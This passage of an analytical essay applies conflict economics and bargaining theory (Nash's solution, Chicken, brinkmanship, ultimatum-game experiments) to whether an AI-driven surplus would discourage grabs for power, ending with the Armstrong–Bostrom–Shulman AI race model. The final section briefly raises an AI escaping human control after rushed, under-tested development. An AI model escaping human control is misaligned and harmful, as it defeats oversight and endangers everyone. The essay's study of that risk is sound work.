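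Their equilibrium condition depends on the return to capital relative to wages, so growth that raised both in the same proportion would not change the size of the predatory sector. This resembles the contest in which the parties pay for arms out of the surplus, because in both cases the prize grows at the same rate as what people give up to fight for it.

Dube and Vargas test the model on data from about 900 Colombian municipalities from 1988 to 2005, when left-wing guerrillas, right-wing paramilitaries and the government were fighting one another. They combine world prices with measures of how much coffee or oil each municipality produced. Coffee prices fell by 68 percent between 1997 and 2003. Relative to places that grew no coffee, this raised casualties by 6 percent and clashes by 8 percent in the average coffee municipality, while attacks by guerrillas rose by 4 percent and those by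 paramilitaries by 7 percent. Wages also fell, as they would have to if the opportunity cost effect explains the increase in violence.

Oil prices rose by 137 percent between 1998 and 2005. This led to 13 percent more paramilitary attacks in the average municipality that produced oil, compared with places without oil, and 27 percent more where oil passed through on its way to market. Local governments' revenue from natural resources also rose. Armed groups drilled into pipelines and sold the oil, and in one case the mayors of six oil towns let a paramilitary group control more than half of the municipal budget.

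Coffee and oil differ in other ways, so Dube and Vargas check more exports. Sugar, bananas, palm and tobacco follow the same pattern as coffee, while coal and gold follow the same pattern as oil. They also use satellite data to check whether farmers switched from coffee to coca when coffee prices fell, which might itself have attracted violence, and find no sign that they did. These results make the two-effect explanation fairly convincing for Colombia, although the percentages come from a draft that predates the published 2013 article.

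### Mines that pay for wars

The Colombian results suggest that seizable wealth attracts violence. African data add evidence that captured wealth then funds more violence. *This Mine is Mine!* (Berman, Couttenier and colleagues, 2017) divided Africa into squares about 55 kilometres across and recorded mining of 14 minerals and conflict events in each from 1997 to 2010. It compared the same mining areas over time as world mineral prices changed.

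When the price of an area's main mineral rose by one standard deviation (a typical fluctuation), the probability of violence there in a given year rose from 16.9 to 22.5 percent. Berman and colleagues estimate that the long rise in mineral prices over this period accounted for 14 to 24 percent of average violence across African countries. Their conflict data include riots and protests, but higher prices increased battles too.

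They then followed particular rebel groups. After a group captured a mining area, its fighting tripled, and some of that fighting took place elsewhere in the country. A rise in the price of minerals from a group's ethnic homeland also spread its operations beyond the homeland. They favour *feasibility* as the explanation, meaning that a mine provides the money to keep a rebellion going. Here the prize pays for further fighting, so a larger prize doesn't make arms less affordable relative to what they might win.

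Berman and colleagues also found less mining-related violence in countries with less corrupt institutions, but little effect from democracy or the rule of law. Transparency schemes that trace the origin of minerals seem to have reduced the risk of conflict somewhat. Such schemes can make it harder for armed groups to turn control of a mine into money, even if the minerals stay just as valuable.

### The average across many windfalls

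The wider literature doesn't support the view that richer prizes simply cause more violence, though the cases of Colombian oil and African mines might suggest it. Blair, Christensen and Rudkin (2020), in *Do Commodity Price Shocks Cause Armed Conflict?*, searched more than 3,300 records and found 46 studies that used plausibly independent changes in world prices to estimate effects on civil conflict. They converted 88 estimates from 37 of these studies to a common scale and combined them.

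On average, commodity prices had no effect on conflict. The estimate was −0.001, meaning that a one standard deviation rise in prices went with a change in conflict of a thousandth of a standard deviation. The average hides opposite effects for different commodities:

| Commodity | Effect of higher prices on conflict | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Agriculture | −0.021 | below 0.001 |
| Oil and gas | +0.010 | 0.001 |
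| Artisanal minerals | +0.004 | 0.027 |
| Commercial minerals | about 0 | 0.90 |

The numbers look tiny partly because of the scale. For coffee-growing areas in Peru and Colombia, the agricultural estimate implies that a 190 percent price rise in the 1990s reduced attacks by 55 percent. But that estimate is less secure than its p-value suggests, because it falls to −0.009 and loses statistical significance when Blair and colleagues allow the true effect to vary between studies. The oil estimate is the same under either method.

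The results for minerals suggest a factor that the contest models omit, which is how easily a resource can be looted. The gold and diamonds that artisanal miners dig for are *lootable*: they are valuable for their weight, can be extracted with simple tools and little skill, and are hard to defend because they are often spread across large areas. Higher prices for these minerals increase conflict, even though mining them provides a lot of jobs, which should discourage fighting. A commercial mine needs engineers and a means of shipping tons of ore, so rebels may not find it worth capturing at any plausible price. Blair and colleagues are wary of this explanation because it rests on only four estimates, and it does not fit easily with the violence that Berman and colleagues found around African mines.

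A comparison of oilfields supports the same idea. *Agricultural Prices and the Onset of Civil War* (Ciccone, 2025) cites work by Andersen and co-authors covering 132 countries between 1962 and 2009. They found that a rise in oil prices escalated civil conflict in countries with much of their oil on land and de-escalated it in countries with much of it offshore. A barrel is worth about the same in either place, but rebels can't easily occupy a drilling platform, and the government still collects the revenue from offshore oil.

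Ciccone's own study concerns full-scale civil wars, with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year. An influential earlier study had found that commodity prices had no effect on whether such wars began, which left open the possibility that better wages prevent skirmishes but not wars. Ciccone reanalyses the same data, which cover 118 low- and middle-income countries from 1957 to 2007. The earlier study let each crop's weight in a country's price index change with the country's exports, which can shift as war approaches. Ciccone fixes the weights and finds that a one standard deviation rise in agricultural prices reduces the chance that a civil war begins by about 30 percent. Changes in a combined index of mineral, oil and gas prices mostly have no significant effect.

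All of these studies concern conflict within countries. Fewer researchers have examined wars between states, which would be the closer comparison for governments competing over AI. Berman and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Caselli, Morelli and Rohner that found natural resources matter in those wars too. But states usually have armies before a windfall arrives, so financing, which seems to matter so much for rebellions in Africa, may matter less to them.

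### How far an AI surplus resembles oil

The studies suggest that the effect of AI would depend on who received the income from it and how easily someone else could take that income. If AI raised wages everywhere, it would make peaceful work more attractive, as a coffee boom does. If it replaced workers and most of the income went to the owners of chips and data centres, the Colombian model implies that it would act like oil. It might be worse than oil in one respect, because armed groups in Colombia had to recruit people who could have worked on farms, while a force made up largely of machines would have few recruits to lose when wages rose.

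Some parts of AI are easier to loot than others. A data centre resembles an offshore platform or a commercial mine because it sits in a known place and needs skilled staff, electricity and replacement parts. An attacker could destroy it more easily than run it. The trained model is a file, which a thief could carry away more easily than a bag of diamonds, but the owner would still have a copy and the thief would need a lot of computing power to profit from it. Tax revenue from AI might be the easiest part to seize, as oil revenue was in the Colombian oil towns, if an attacker could control the officials who spend it.

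The windfalls were too small to reveal much about curvature. Even in the Colombian oil boom, the price rose only 2.4-fold, and most of the people fighting over the oil were poor before and after. Their behaviour can show that rapacity exists at low incomes, but not whether it would fade in people who were already a thousand times richer, which is the case Drexler's argument depends on.

Drexler's parties can also secure a share of the gains by agreement, an option most of these armed groups lacked. A paramilitary group that left the pipeline alone had no agreed claim to the oil money, so a higher oil price made violence more rewarding but not restraint. In the running example, A can have half of the surplus by signing an agreement.

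## What a stronger fallback buys in a negotiated division

Even if A intends to sign an agreement, it may arm first to get better terms. A therefore needs to know how much more of the enlarged total it would get by improving its fallback before negotiating. The standard way to calculate this comes from the mathematician John Nash, and Drexler's argument holds up rather better under it than it did in the contests.

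### Nash's bargaining solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two rational and equally skilled bargainers should expect to get if each knows the other's preferences. He listed conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet, without modelling the bargainers' offers and counter-offers. No other available deal should be better for both parties. If their situations are identical, they should gain equally. Removing deals they would not have chosen should not change their choice. The outcome should not depend on the scale used to measure each party's utility.

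Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions: the parties choose the division that maximizes the product of their gains. If V is the total, x is A's part of it, and d₁ and d₂ are the fallbacks of A and B, the product is

[u(x) − u(d₁)] × [u(V − x) − u(d₂)].

When utility is linear, this product is largest when both parties gain the same amount over their fallbacks, so A receives

x = (V + d₁ − d₂)/2.

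Each party gets its fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted. If A's fallback rises by one unit, A secures one more unit but there is one unit less to share, so A gains half a unit.

That half unit doesn't depend on V, so A gains it whether the total grows by half or a thousandfold. A larger total by itself therefore neither lowers nor raises the return on threat investment, whereas a larger prize in Tullock's contest raises it.

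Half a unit also does little to bring A closer to a 90/10 split. If the total is 2,000 units and B's fallback is one unit, A would need a fallback of 1,601 units to get 1,800 under Nash's rule.

### Curvature and the size of the fallback

Nash offered linear utility only as an approximation that holds over a limited range of amounts, and a thousandfold increase is well outside such a range. With logarithmic utility, the product of gains is largest when

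x × ln(x/d₁) = (V − x) × ln((V − x)/d₂).

Each side of this equation is one party's gain from agreement divided by its marginal utility. This ratio compares what the party would lose if the talks broke down with what one more unit is worth to it. Improving A's fallback shrinks the left side, so the division has to shift in A's favour until the two sides are equal again.

Suppose the parties start with the same fallback, d, and let r be the equal split divided by that fallback, or V/2d. If A improves its fallback by 1 percent, its part of the total rises by

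1/(2(1 + ln r)) percent.

In the running example, r equals G. The rise is 0.36 percent when the total grows by half and 0.063 percent when it grows a thousandfold.

A small percentage of a vast total can still be a large amount. At G = 1000, A gains 0.63 units by improving its fallback by a hundredth of a unit. At G = 1.5, the same improvement brings about 0.005 units. The return in resources is more than a hundred times as large in the richer world because B is also rich and loses little utility by giving up each unit. But A also gains little utility from each unit, so its return in utility is less than a fifth of what it is at G = 1.5.

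The next table extends this to other curvatures. It shows how much utility A gains in the settlement from a small improvement in its fallback, as a percentage of what the same amount of resources is worth to A today.

| Curvature (γ) | G = 1.5 | G = 10 | G = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 30% | 25% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 36% | 15% | 6.3% |
| 1.5 | 30% | 6.7% | 0.5% |
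| 2 | 25% | 2.6% | 0.025% |

If A cares equally about the present and the future and has linear utility, threat investment is worthwhile if each unit spent improves A's fallback by more than two units. With a thousandfold surplus, that threshold rises to about 16 units under logarithmic utility and about 4,000 with γ = 2.

Drexler's logarithm therefore supports his conclusion here, although it didn't in the contest. In a negotiation, any curvature lowers the return on threats as the surplus grows. But if γ is below 1, the return levels off above zero, at 25 percent when γ = 0.5.

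The two models differ because arms in the contest won a share of the enlarged total, while in the table each party's fallback stays at one unit. Suppose instead that a breakdown would cost each party only half of its equal split, as in the milder failure considered earlier. Each fallback is then G/2, and r is 2 however large the surplus is. Improving the fallback by 1 percent now raises a logarithmic party's part by 0.30 percent at every G. Since equal percentages are worth equal amounts of utility to such a party, abundance no longer gives it any reason to spend less. (With γ above 1 the utility return still falls, as it did in the contest.)

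For a bargainer with logarithmic utility, the value of a stronger fallback depends on the ratio of the surplus to the fallbacks, not on the surplus's size alone. If the parties can produce the surplus only together, a bigger surplus makes their fallbacks relatively unimportant. But if either party could develop advanced AI alone and keep most of the benefits, its fallback would grow almost as fast as the total. Agreement would then add little to what that party could expect without it, and a better fallback would be worth about as much as before.

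### Threats that a party chooses

Nash's 1950 article excluded threats by assuming that neither party could affect the other's well-being without its consent. He removed this restriction in *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), where each party first commits to an action it will take if the talks fail. The outcome of carrying out both threats becomes the fallback, and the parties then divide the total as before.

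With linear utility, A's part depends on d₁ − d₂, so lowering B's fallback by a unit helps A as much as raising its own by a unit. A might therefore choose a threat that would hurt both of them if carried out. For example, if a breakdown would leave A with half a unit and B with nothing, A would get a quarter of a unit more in the settlement than if a breakdown would leave each with one unit.

Threats against what B holds today don't win A much of a large total. With linear utility, threatening to destroy B's whole unit, at no cost to A, would gain A only half a unit. Threats are more powerful with logarithmic utility, because B fears ruin. If a breakdown would leave B with a tenth of its unit and A with all of its unit, A gets 73 percent of the total at G = 1.5 but only 56 percent at G = 1000, and the utility A gains from the threat falls by about two thirds.

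If A has logarithmic utility and B's fallback is still its one unit, A would need a fallback of about 1,000 units to get 90 percent of the thousandfold total. That is as much as an equal split would give it. So a party that hopes for a 90/10 split needs some way to capture a large part of the new wealth without an agreement, and weapons that threaten only today's wealth would not be enough.

B also has to believe the threat. If carrying it out would hurt A, A would prefer not to do so once the talks had failed. Nash's model avoids this problem by binding the parties to their threats. In *Strategic bargaining in the variable threat game*, Houba and Bolt (1997) modelled the talks as alternating offers that might break down at any point, and also studied a version without commitment. Their results differed from those of the standard models, and they could recover the original results only by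 adding assumptions.

In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) gave Nash's solution a firmer basis by developing a suggestion he had made but not pursued. They then applied similar reasoning to parties that deal with each other indefinitely and can sign contracts, and found that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in these relationships than in Nash's one-off negotiation. Nash's solution therefore seems a better guide to long relationships between states than to a single negotiation in which either side could be bluffing.

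### Rules that give threats less weight

In Nash's model, the parties can choose any available threat without making the total smaller, but real weapons use up resources even if nobody fires them. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) included this loss in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* and asked whether some ways of dividing a resource lead to less arming than others.

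In their model, two parties claim the same piece of land. Each also has some secure land and a supply of labour, which it can use to make guns or produce goods. The parties can't enforce an agreement to limit guns. Once armed, they could fight for all of the contested land, with their guns determining the odds. They prefer to divide it because land has diminishing returns, so half of it for certain is worth more than an even chance of all or nothing. They know in advance which rule they will use to divide it.

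Anbarci and colleagues compare three such rules. The *split-the-surplus* rule gives both parties the same gain over their fallbacks. The *equal sacrifice* rule makes both parties fall short of their ideals by the same amount, where a party's ideal is the most it could get while leaving the other no worse off than in a fight. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky* rule moves both parties the same fraction of the way from fallback to ideal.

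If the parties are identical, they make the most guns under split-the-surplus and the fewest under equal sacrifice. Each gets half the land under every rule, so the extra guns are wasted and both parties do best under equal sacrifice.

Under split-the-surplus, a gun directly raises A's fallback and lowers B's. It also uses labour that would have added to the surplus, but B bears part of that loss. Under equal sacrifice, the lost labour lowers A's own ideal, and so the amount A receives. The gun helps A only indirectly, by lowering B's ideal, because A would now do better in a fight and B would have to leave A more land. A therefore bears more of the loss from its guns and benefits less from them than under split-the-surplus.

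The three rules differ only because of diminishing returns. In the running example, they all give the same result as Nash's formula when utility is linear, but they diverge as the surplus grows when utility is logarithmic. The table shows the percentage by which A's part rises when A improves its fallback by 1 percent, starting from equal fallbacks of one unit.

| Rule | G = 1.5 | G = 10 | G = 1000 |
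|---|---|---|---|
| Split-the-surplus | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nash | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.063 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.046 |
| Equal sacrifice | 0.25 | 0.026 | 0.00025 |

Under split-the-surplus, both parties multiply their fallbacks by the same factor, so they divide even a thousandfold total in proportion to what they would have had without a deal. A party with twice the other's fallback gets two thirds of the total. Abundance therefore gives these parties no reason to arm less. Under equal sacrifice, each party's ideal is close to 2,000 units, and a small change in a fallback of one unit hardly affects that ideal. The choice of rule can therefore matter more than the size of the surplus.

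Anbarci and colleagues suggest that diplomats who routinely denounce threats may be helping to maintain a norm against rewarding threats. Such a norm would save resources for everybody, but the researchers assume the rule in their model and don't explain how the parties come to share it. A party good at making threats would prefer a different rule. In simulations with unequal parties, equal sacrifice remained best for both unless the inequality was substantial. With large enough differences, no rule was best for both.

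### Gains from trade and unarmed peace

None of these rules removed arming entirely in that model, but Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, found that some of them can if the countries also have enough to gain from trade. In their model, two equally endowed countries each turn part of a resource, such as land or oil, into guns. If they go to war, the winner takes everything that is left and there is no trade. If they settle, they divide what is left, make different goods and trade. Trade adds more to output when the two goods are less alike.

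Each country would spend half of its resources on guns under war, and less under any of the settlement rules. Nash bargaining always leads to some arming, as Garfinkel and Syropoulos stress, but the amount can be trivial when the gains from trade are large. The model implies that, under Nash's rule, each country spends 37 percent of its resources on guns if trade raises output by 41 percent, 20 percent if trade doubles output, and 4 percent if trade quadruples it. If we stretch the model to a thousandfold gain, the share falls to about a thousandth of 1 percent.

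The countries never disarm completely under Nash's rule because the first gun is decisive, as in Tullock's contest. It uses almost no resources, but its owner's share of the settlement jumps. The countries might be able to disarm under Nash's rule if the odds changed more gradually.

Under equal sacrifice, the countries do without guns if trade at least doubles output. Each would then rather have half of the resource and a trading partner than all of it and no partner. Even if a country could choose the division alone, it would leave its rival enough to trade with. Its ideal division therefore depends on the benefits of trade, not on the least its rival would accept to avoid a war. Guns can't change that ideal, so they would be a pure waste.

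Under the split-the-surplus rule, when trade multiplies output by between two and four, it is stable for both countries to have guns and also stable for neither to. A country has to arm if its rival is armed, but if its rival is unarmed it prefers to stay unarmed too, because a gun would bring it so much of the resource that this would ruin the trade it wants.

Once trade more than quadruples output, the pattern in which both countries stay unarmed no longer holds. The rule now leaves even an unarmed rival enough of the resource to make trade worthwhile, so a country can arm, take a larger share and still keep most of the benefits of trade. Greater gains from cooperation can therefore make disarmament less stable, even though they reduce arming when both countries are armed.

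Garfinkel and Syropoulos chose conditions that favour peace. In their model, war destroys all of the gains from trade, so a larger gain never improves any country's fallback. The countries also divide the resource only once. If they had to divide it again later and could not make binding commitments in advance, each might see eliminating its rival through war as a way to save on future weapons. Garfinkel and Syropoulos warn that war could then break out under some conditions.

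### What people do with a better fallback

These models assume that bargainers make full use of their fallbacks. Economists can test this assumption by giving people money to divide. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) reports an experiment in which 176 participants at the University of Aberdeen bargained in anonymous pairs over £10. Before each negotiation, they spent five minutes using a key to convert strings of letters into numbers, and each completed string added 15 pence to their fallback. One member of each pair usually had shorter strings, so the two fallbacks tended to differ.

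In some pairs, both people made a single demand at the same time and got their fallbacks if the demands added up to more than £10. Other pairs had two minutes to exchange proposals. Nash's formula predicts that a person will get 50 pence more for each extra pound in their own fallback and 50 pence less for each extra pound in the other person's. Anbarci and Feltovich added the sizes of the two effects, so a score of 1 would mean that people responded as strongly as the formula predicts.

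| | Simultaneous demands | Two minutes of proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Both fallbacks at or below £5 | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| One fallback above £5 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

The response was below 1 in every case, although the last figure is close enough to 1 that the difference could be due to chance. Risk aversion doesn't seem to be the reason, because according to Anbarci and Feltovich, the usual models of it predict a response of at least 1. That fits the calculation above, where logarithmic bargainers gained slightly more than half a unit for each unit of fallback at G = 1.5.

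Participants seem to have been strongly drawn to the equal split. When both people could accept £5 each without losing money, equal splits made up 54 percent of the agreements in the simultaneous game and 42 percent in the game with proposals. When one person had a fallback worth more than £5, these figures dropped to 5 and 8 percent. The experiment doesn't show whether participants valued fairness or settled on the equal split because it was the obvious point of agreement.

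Other experiments have found that people respond too weakly. In an earlier study, Anbarci and Feltovich assigned the fallbacks instead of letting people earn them, and the response was about 40 percent of the prediction with simultaneous demands and 60 percent with proposals. Fischer and co-authors found about three quarters of the predicted response in a variant of the simultaneous game. In face-to-face negotiations that Hoffman and Spitzer ran in 1982, many people even agreed to equal splits that left them with much less than their fallback.

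If governments behaved similarly, this would give Drexler's argument some support that doesn't depend on curvature. When the parties can only produce the surplus together, an equal split gives each party more than its fallback, and people made the least use of their bargaining position under these conditions. This support would disappear if one party could get more than half of the enlarged total alone. It is also less clear what an equal split would mean for two countries with different populations than for two students dividing £10.

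The experiment also gives some evidence on investment. Only half of the rounds ended in a negotiation. In the others, participants kept their 15 pence per string, so a string was worth about twice what the theory says it was worth when a negotiation followed. Comparing the two kinds of round, Anbarci and Feltovich found only weak signs that people worked less for the lower return. But the participants had little else to do for those five minutes, while a government that builds missiles has to give up something else.

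## Whether a greedy demand still provokes a fight

In Nash's model the bargainers always reach an agreement, so A never has to fear that B will refuse. Drexler's argument depends on that fear, because if a greedy demand doesn't provoke a fight, A can safely take the extra share, however little it is worth. Yet in the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, he says that after a thousandfold expansion one party could take a large share "and everyone would still be way ahead". B would then have a lot to lose by fighting for more.

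### From the prisoner's dilemma to Chicken

A small game shows when B would rather fight. A and B each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to share equally or demand 90 percent. If only one demands 90 percent, the other yields and gets 10 percent. If both do, they fight and each ends up with the one unit it has now. The payoffs below use logarithmic utility, with the utility of present holdings set at zero.

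| | G = 1.5 | G = 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | 0.41 each | 6.9 each |
| One demands, the other yields | 0.99 and −1.20 | 7.5 and 5.3 |
| Both demand | 0 each | 0 each |

When the total grows by half, a party that yields keeps only 0.3 units, so it would rather clash. Demanding is then better whatever the other party does, so both demand, and each gets a payoff of 0 when it could have had 0.41. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*, after two suspects who each do best by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* applies it to national defence, which citizens would not pay for voluntarily because each would rather let the others pay.

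When the total grows a thousandfold, a party that yields keeps 200 units, so it would much rather yield than clash. The game is now *Chicken*, named after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each driver wants the other to swerve, but would rather swerve than crash.

The change comes at G = 5, where a tenth of the total equals the one unit each party has today. Curvature doesn't affect this point, because any party prefers more than one unit to one unit.

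The political scientist Jervis (1978) explained why such a change might help. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, he argued that states cooperate more easily when they can survive being exploited and would be badly hurt if cooperation broke down. A state that can survive being cheated doesn't have to cheat first, and can wait to see what the other side does. Above G = 5, B is in roughly this position, so it has less reason to make a greedy demand out of fear. But A can see that B would survive being exploited, and may exploit it for that reason.

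Equal sharing is therefore not stable in either game. If A is sure that B will share, A does better by demanding. In Chicken there are two stable outcomes in which one party demands and the other yields, but nothing in the game determines which party gets to demand. There is also a *mixed equilibrium*, in which each party demands just often enough to leave the other indifferent between demanding and sharing. The chance that each demands is

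q = E / (E + Y),

where E is the utility of the extra share and Y is how much better yielding is than clashing. At G = 1000, q is 0.59 / (0.59 + 5.30), or 10 percent, and the parties clash 1 percent of the time. They needn't literally roll dice. The 10 percent can also describe A's uncertainty about what sort of government it faces.

The chance of a clash depends heavily on curvature:

| Curvature (γ) | G = 1.5 | G = 10 | G = 100 | G = 1000 |
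|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear) | 100% | 79% | 65% | 64% |
| 1 (logarithmic) | 100% | 21% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 100% | 0.7% | 0.002% | 0.00002% |

With logarithmic utility, abundance makes fights rare, as Drexler expects. But a party that makes a greedy demand at G = 1000 gets what it wants nine times in ten, because the other party has usually chosen to share and so yields. With γ = 2, hardly anyone makes a greedy demand, which is much closer to the future Drexler envisions. Parties with linear utility still clash almost two thirds of the time, even though each would rather yield than clash.

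### The reward for committing first

If A can announce its demand before B decides, and B believes that A won't back down, B does best to yield when G is above 5. A then gets the extra share, which adds 0.59 to its utility at any G if utility is logarithmic. The difference in utility between committing and yielding is larger, at ln 9, or about 2.2, and also doesn't depend on G. Parties with logarithmic utility therefore have as much reason to compete to commit first over a thousandfold surplus as over a tenfold one. With γ = 2, the difference falls from 0.44 for the tenfold surplus to 0.004 for the thousandfold one.

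Commitment means giving up the ability to back down. In Chicken, a driver could throw the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see it. A government could pass a law against accepting less than 90 percent, or hand the decision to retaliate to an automatic system. This works only if B learns of it in time, and B can commit too. If both commit before either learns that the other has, they crash.

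A can also use *brinkmanship*, which means deliberately running a risk that events will escalate beyond anyone's control. Suppose that if B refuses A's demand, the parties clash with probability r and otherwise split the total equally. With logarithmic utility, B yields if r is greater than ln 5 / ln G. This threshold is 70 percent when G is 10, but only 23 percent when G is 1000. The more B stands to get from a peaceful settlement, the smaller the risk needed to make it give up four fifths of its share.

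A runs the same risk. If A creates just enough risk to make B yield and B stands firm anyway, A's expected loss is r × ln G, which equals ln 5, or 1.61, at every G. If B yields, A gains 0.59. A should therefore try brinkmanship if it is at least 73 percent sure that B will yield, whether the surplus is tenfold or thousandfold. With γ = 2, it has to be 90 percent sure at every G. A larger surplus lets A make its threat with a smaller risk of disaster, but it doesn't make brinkmanship less worthwhile.

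These calculations fix A's demand at 90 percent. But at G = 1000, B would be better off with anything above one unit, or 0.05 percent of the total, so A could demand much more. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* lets the size of the demand vary. A coercer demands part of an item worth 1, and the target either gives it up or fights a war for the whole item. If the coercer knows everything about the target, it demands a share equal to its own chance of winning plus the target's cost of war, and the target accepts. A target with a higher cost of war therefore faces a larger demand.

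Wars start in Sechser's model because the coercer doesn't know how much the target minds fighting. For example, suppose the coercer, A, has a 30 percent chance of winning a war against the target, B. Fighting would lower A's payoff by 0.1, and B's by 0.1 if B is tough or 0.3 if B is weak. To avoid war, a tough B would give up to 0.4 of the item, and a weak B up to 0.6. If A thinks B is more likely to be weak than tough, it does best to demand 0.6 and risk war.

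Now suppose abundance doubles all three costs relative to the item. A tough B would give up 0.5 and a weak B 0.9, so A's bold demand rises from 0.6 to 0.9. A will still make the bold demand if the chance that B is tough is below 50 percent. War is twice as destructive, but A is just as willing to risk it because it has more to gain by frightening B. If only A's own cost doubled, A would be more cautious and make the bold demand only if the chance of a tough B was below 40 percent. So whether abundance makes greedy demands safer or rarer depends on whose losses grow fastest. Sechser also cites evidence that threats by states with a nuclear advantage tend to fail more often, which fits his view that strength tempts states to ask for too much.

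### Ultimatum games for a year's income

Economists have studied refusals directly with the *ultimatum game*. One person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, but people often reject offers below 20 or 30 percent. B's tenth would be well below that.

These experiments usually involve small sums. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen and colleagues (2011) remark that many people might turn down 1 percent of ten dollars, but ask how many would turn down 1 percent of ten million. Earlier studies had found that higher stakes made little difference to rejections, but proposers in them rarely made offers low enough to test the question. Andersen and colleagues therefore ran the game in villages in Northeast India, with stakes from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and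 explained to proposers why a low offer could pay. The largest stake was worth about 1,600 hours' wages, so even a tenth of it was roughly a month's work.

Proposers followed the hint, and 88 percent of offers were below 30 percent of the stake. In one version of the experiment, rejection rates fell from 46 percent at the lowest stake to 36 percent, 20 percent and finally zero at the highest, according to the survey by Karagözoğlu and Urhan (2016), *The Effect of Stake Size in Experimental Bargaining and Distribution Games*. *On Varying the Stakes in Ultimatum Games (2011)* (2015), a blog summary of the paper, reports one rejection in 24 at the highest stake and more than a quarter at the next highest, which was still about a month's income. Its figures presumably differ from the survey's because it covers more than one version.

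One rejection in 24 is about 4 percent, though with so few trials the true rate could easily be several times higher. If B were equally likely to refuse a tenth of a thousandfold total, A would make the demand if it had logarithmic utility, because its break-even risk would be 7.8 percent. With γ = 2, the break-even risk is 0.04 percent, so A would share. Drexler's premise can therefore hold despite the Indian results if A's wants level off quickly, because even a small risk of a fight would then deter A.

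Other experiments found a similar but less dramatic effect than the Indian one. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe a study by Slonim and Roth in Slovakia, where people rejected 26 percent of unequal offers when the stake was worth 2.5 hours' wages and 14 percent when it was worth 62.5 hours'. Straub and Murnighan asked people for the lowest offer they would accept. The average was 20 percent of stakes between 10 and 100 dollars, and 10.5 percent of an imaginary million dollars. On average, these people claimed they would turn down 100,000 dollars rather than let someone else keep 900,000, though they might well have accepted it if the money had been real.

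Proposers don't seem to take much advantage of this weakening resistance. *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers* (Larney, Rotella and Barclay, 2019) combined 31 studies and found that larger stakes had almost no effect on ultimatum offers (0.02 standard deviations) and slightly reduced offers (by 0.14 standard deviations) in the *dictator game*, where the other person can't refuse. Offers average about 28 percent in the dictator game and 40 to 50 percent in the ultimatum game in industrialized societies. Fear of refusal may explain much of that gap, and this gives Drexler some support, because people in A's position behave as if greed were risky. The proposers in India are the exception. They had heard the case for low offers, as a government with a staff of strategists probably would have.

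### Why B might refuse a fortune

People who reject low offers give up money to stop someone else from getting more. In the model of *Social preferences or moral concerns* (2025), a responder refuses some positive offers if and only if they have some spite, meaning they would pay to leave the other person worse off. Responders also require a higher offer if they judge an action by what would happen if everyone did the same.

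Whether a large enough offer can overcome such motives again depends on the curvature of utility. Karagözoğlu and Urhan describe a theory by the economist Matthew Rabin in which the satisfaction of responding to unfairness is limited but the value of money isn't, so the money matters more when the stakes are high enough. Logarithmic utility fits this theory. If refusing an insulting demand is worth 1 to B on the scale used here, B refuses an offer of a tenth of the total when G is below about 14 and accepts it when G is higher.

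But with γ = 2, the value of money has a ceiling too. Yielding is then better than clashing by 1 − 5/G, which is always less than 1, so the same B would refuse at every G. Such a B would care about the insult as much as it cared about unlimited wealth. That would be unusually strong pride, though perhaps not for a country told to accept a tenth forever. When utility flattens quickly, A becomes less greedy, but B can also become harder to buy off.

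B may also refuse because it expects to meet A again. In a second version of Sechser's model, another crisis may follow, and a weak target can appear tough by rejecting a demand it would otherwise accept. In the numerical example, a weak B will give up as much as 0.6 of the item in a single crisis, but only 0.5 if it expects a second crisis that matters half as much. A foresees this and asks for less, so B's concern for its reputation can restrain A without a fight. This concern may matter most to great powers, since Jervis observes that a retreat that would look normal for a small state can make a large one seem weak and invite further attacks.

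A coercer can misjudge whether a demand will provoke a fight. In 1939, Stalin demanded territory and bases from Finland to protect Leningrad, believing that the Finns would not dare resist a much stronger army. They refused, and the Soviet Union lost perhaps 127,000 soldiers in the war that followed. Finland ceded more land than Stalin had first asked for. Sechser concludes that both sides overestimated their bargaining power.

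He also agrees with Schelling that a threat works only with an assurance that giving in won't lead to more demands. B would need that assurance even at G = 1000, and would need it more if each concession weakened its ability to resist the next demand. If B accepts a tenth of the total, it has 200 units. If A then makes three more demands, each for nine tenths of what B has left, B falls to 20 units, then 2, then 0.2, which is less than it has today. If B expects those later demands, it has good reason to fight over the original one.

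## Racing as a threat investment that risks a shared catastrophe

In the models of coercion, B could always avoid a fight by yielding. But an AI race can end in disaster without a fight, and yielding would not protect B from a disaster that A caused.

Few investments could improve a party's bargaining position as much as a lead in AI. A party that built advanced AI first could produce much of the new wealth alone, which would give it an unusually strong fallback. Under Nash's rule, it would need such a fallback to win 90 percent of a vast total. It might also be able to disable its rival's weapons or power grid, which would lower the rival's fallback.

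Racing for that lead also creates a danger that stored missiles do not. Developers can move faster by testing less, but everyone suffers if the resulting AI escapes human control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that racing trades some safety for a competitive advantage and makes opponents more likely to race. A could then end up with more risk and hardly any lead.

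### Enmity between the teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small model that several later studies build on. In the model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that the AI works, and if it doesn't work, there is a disaster.

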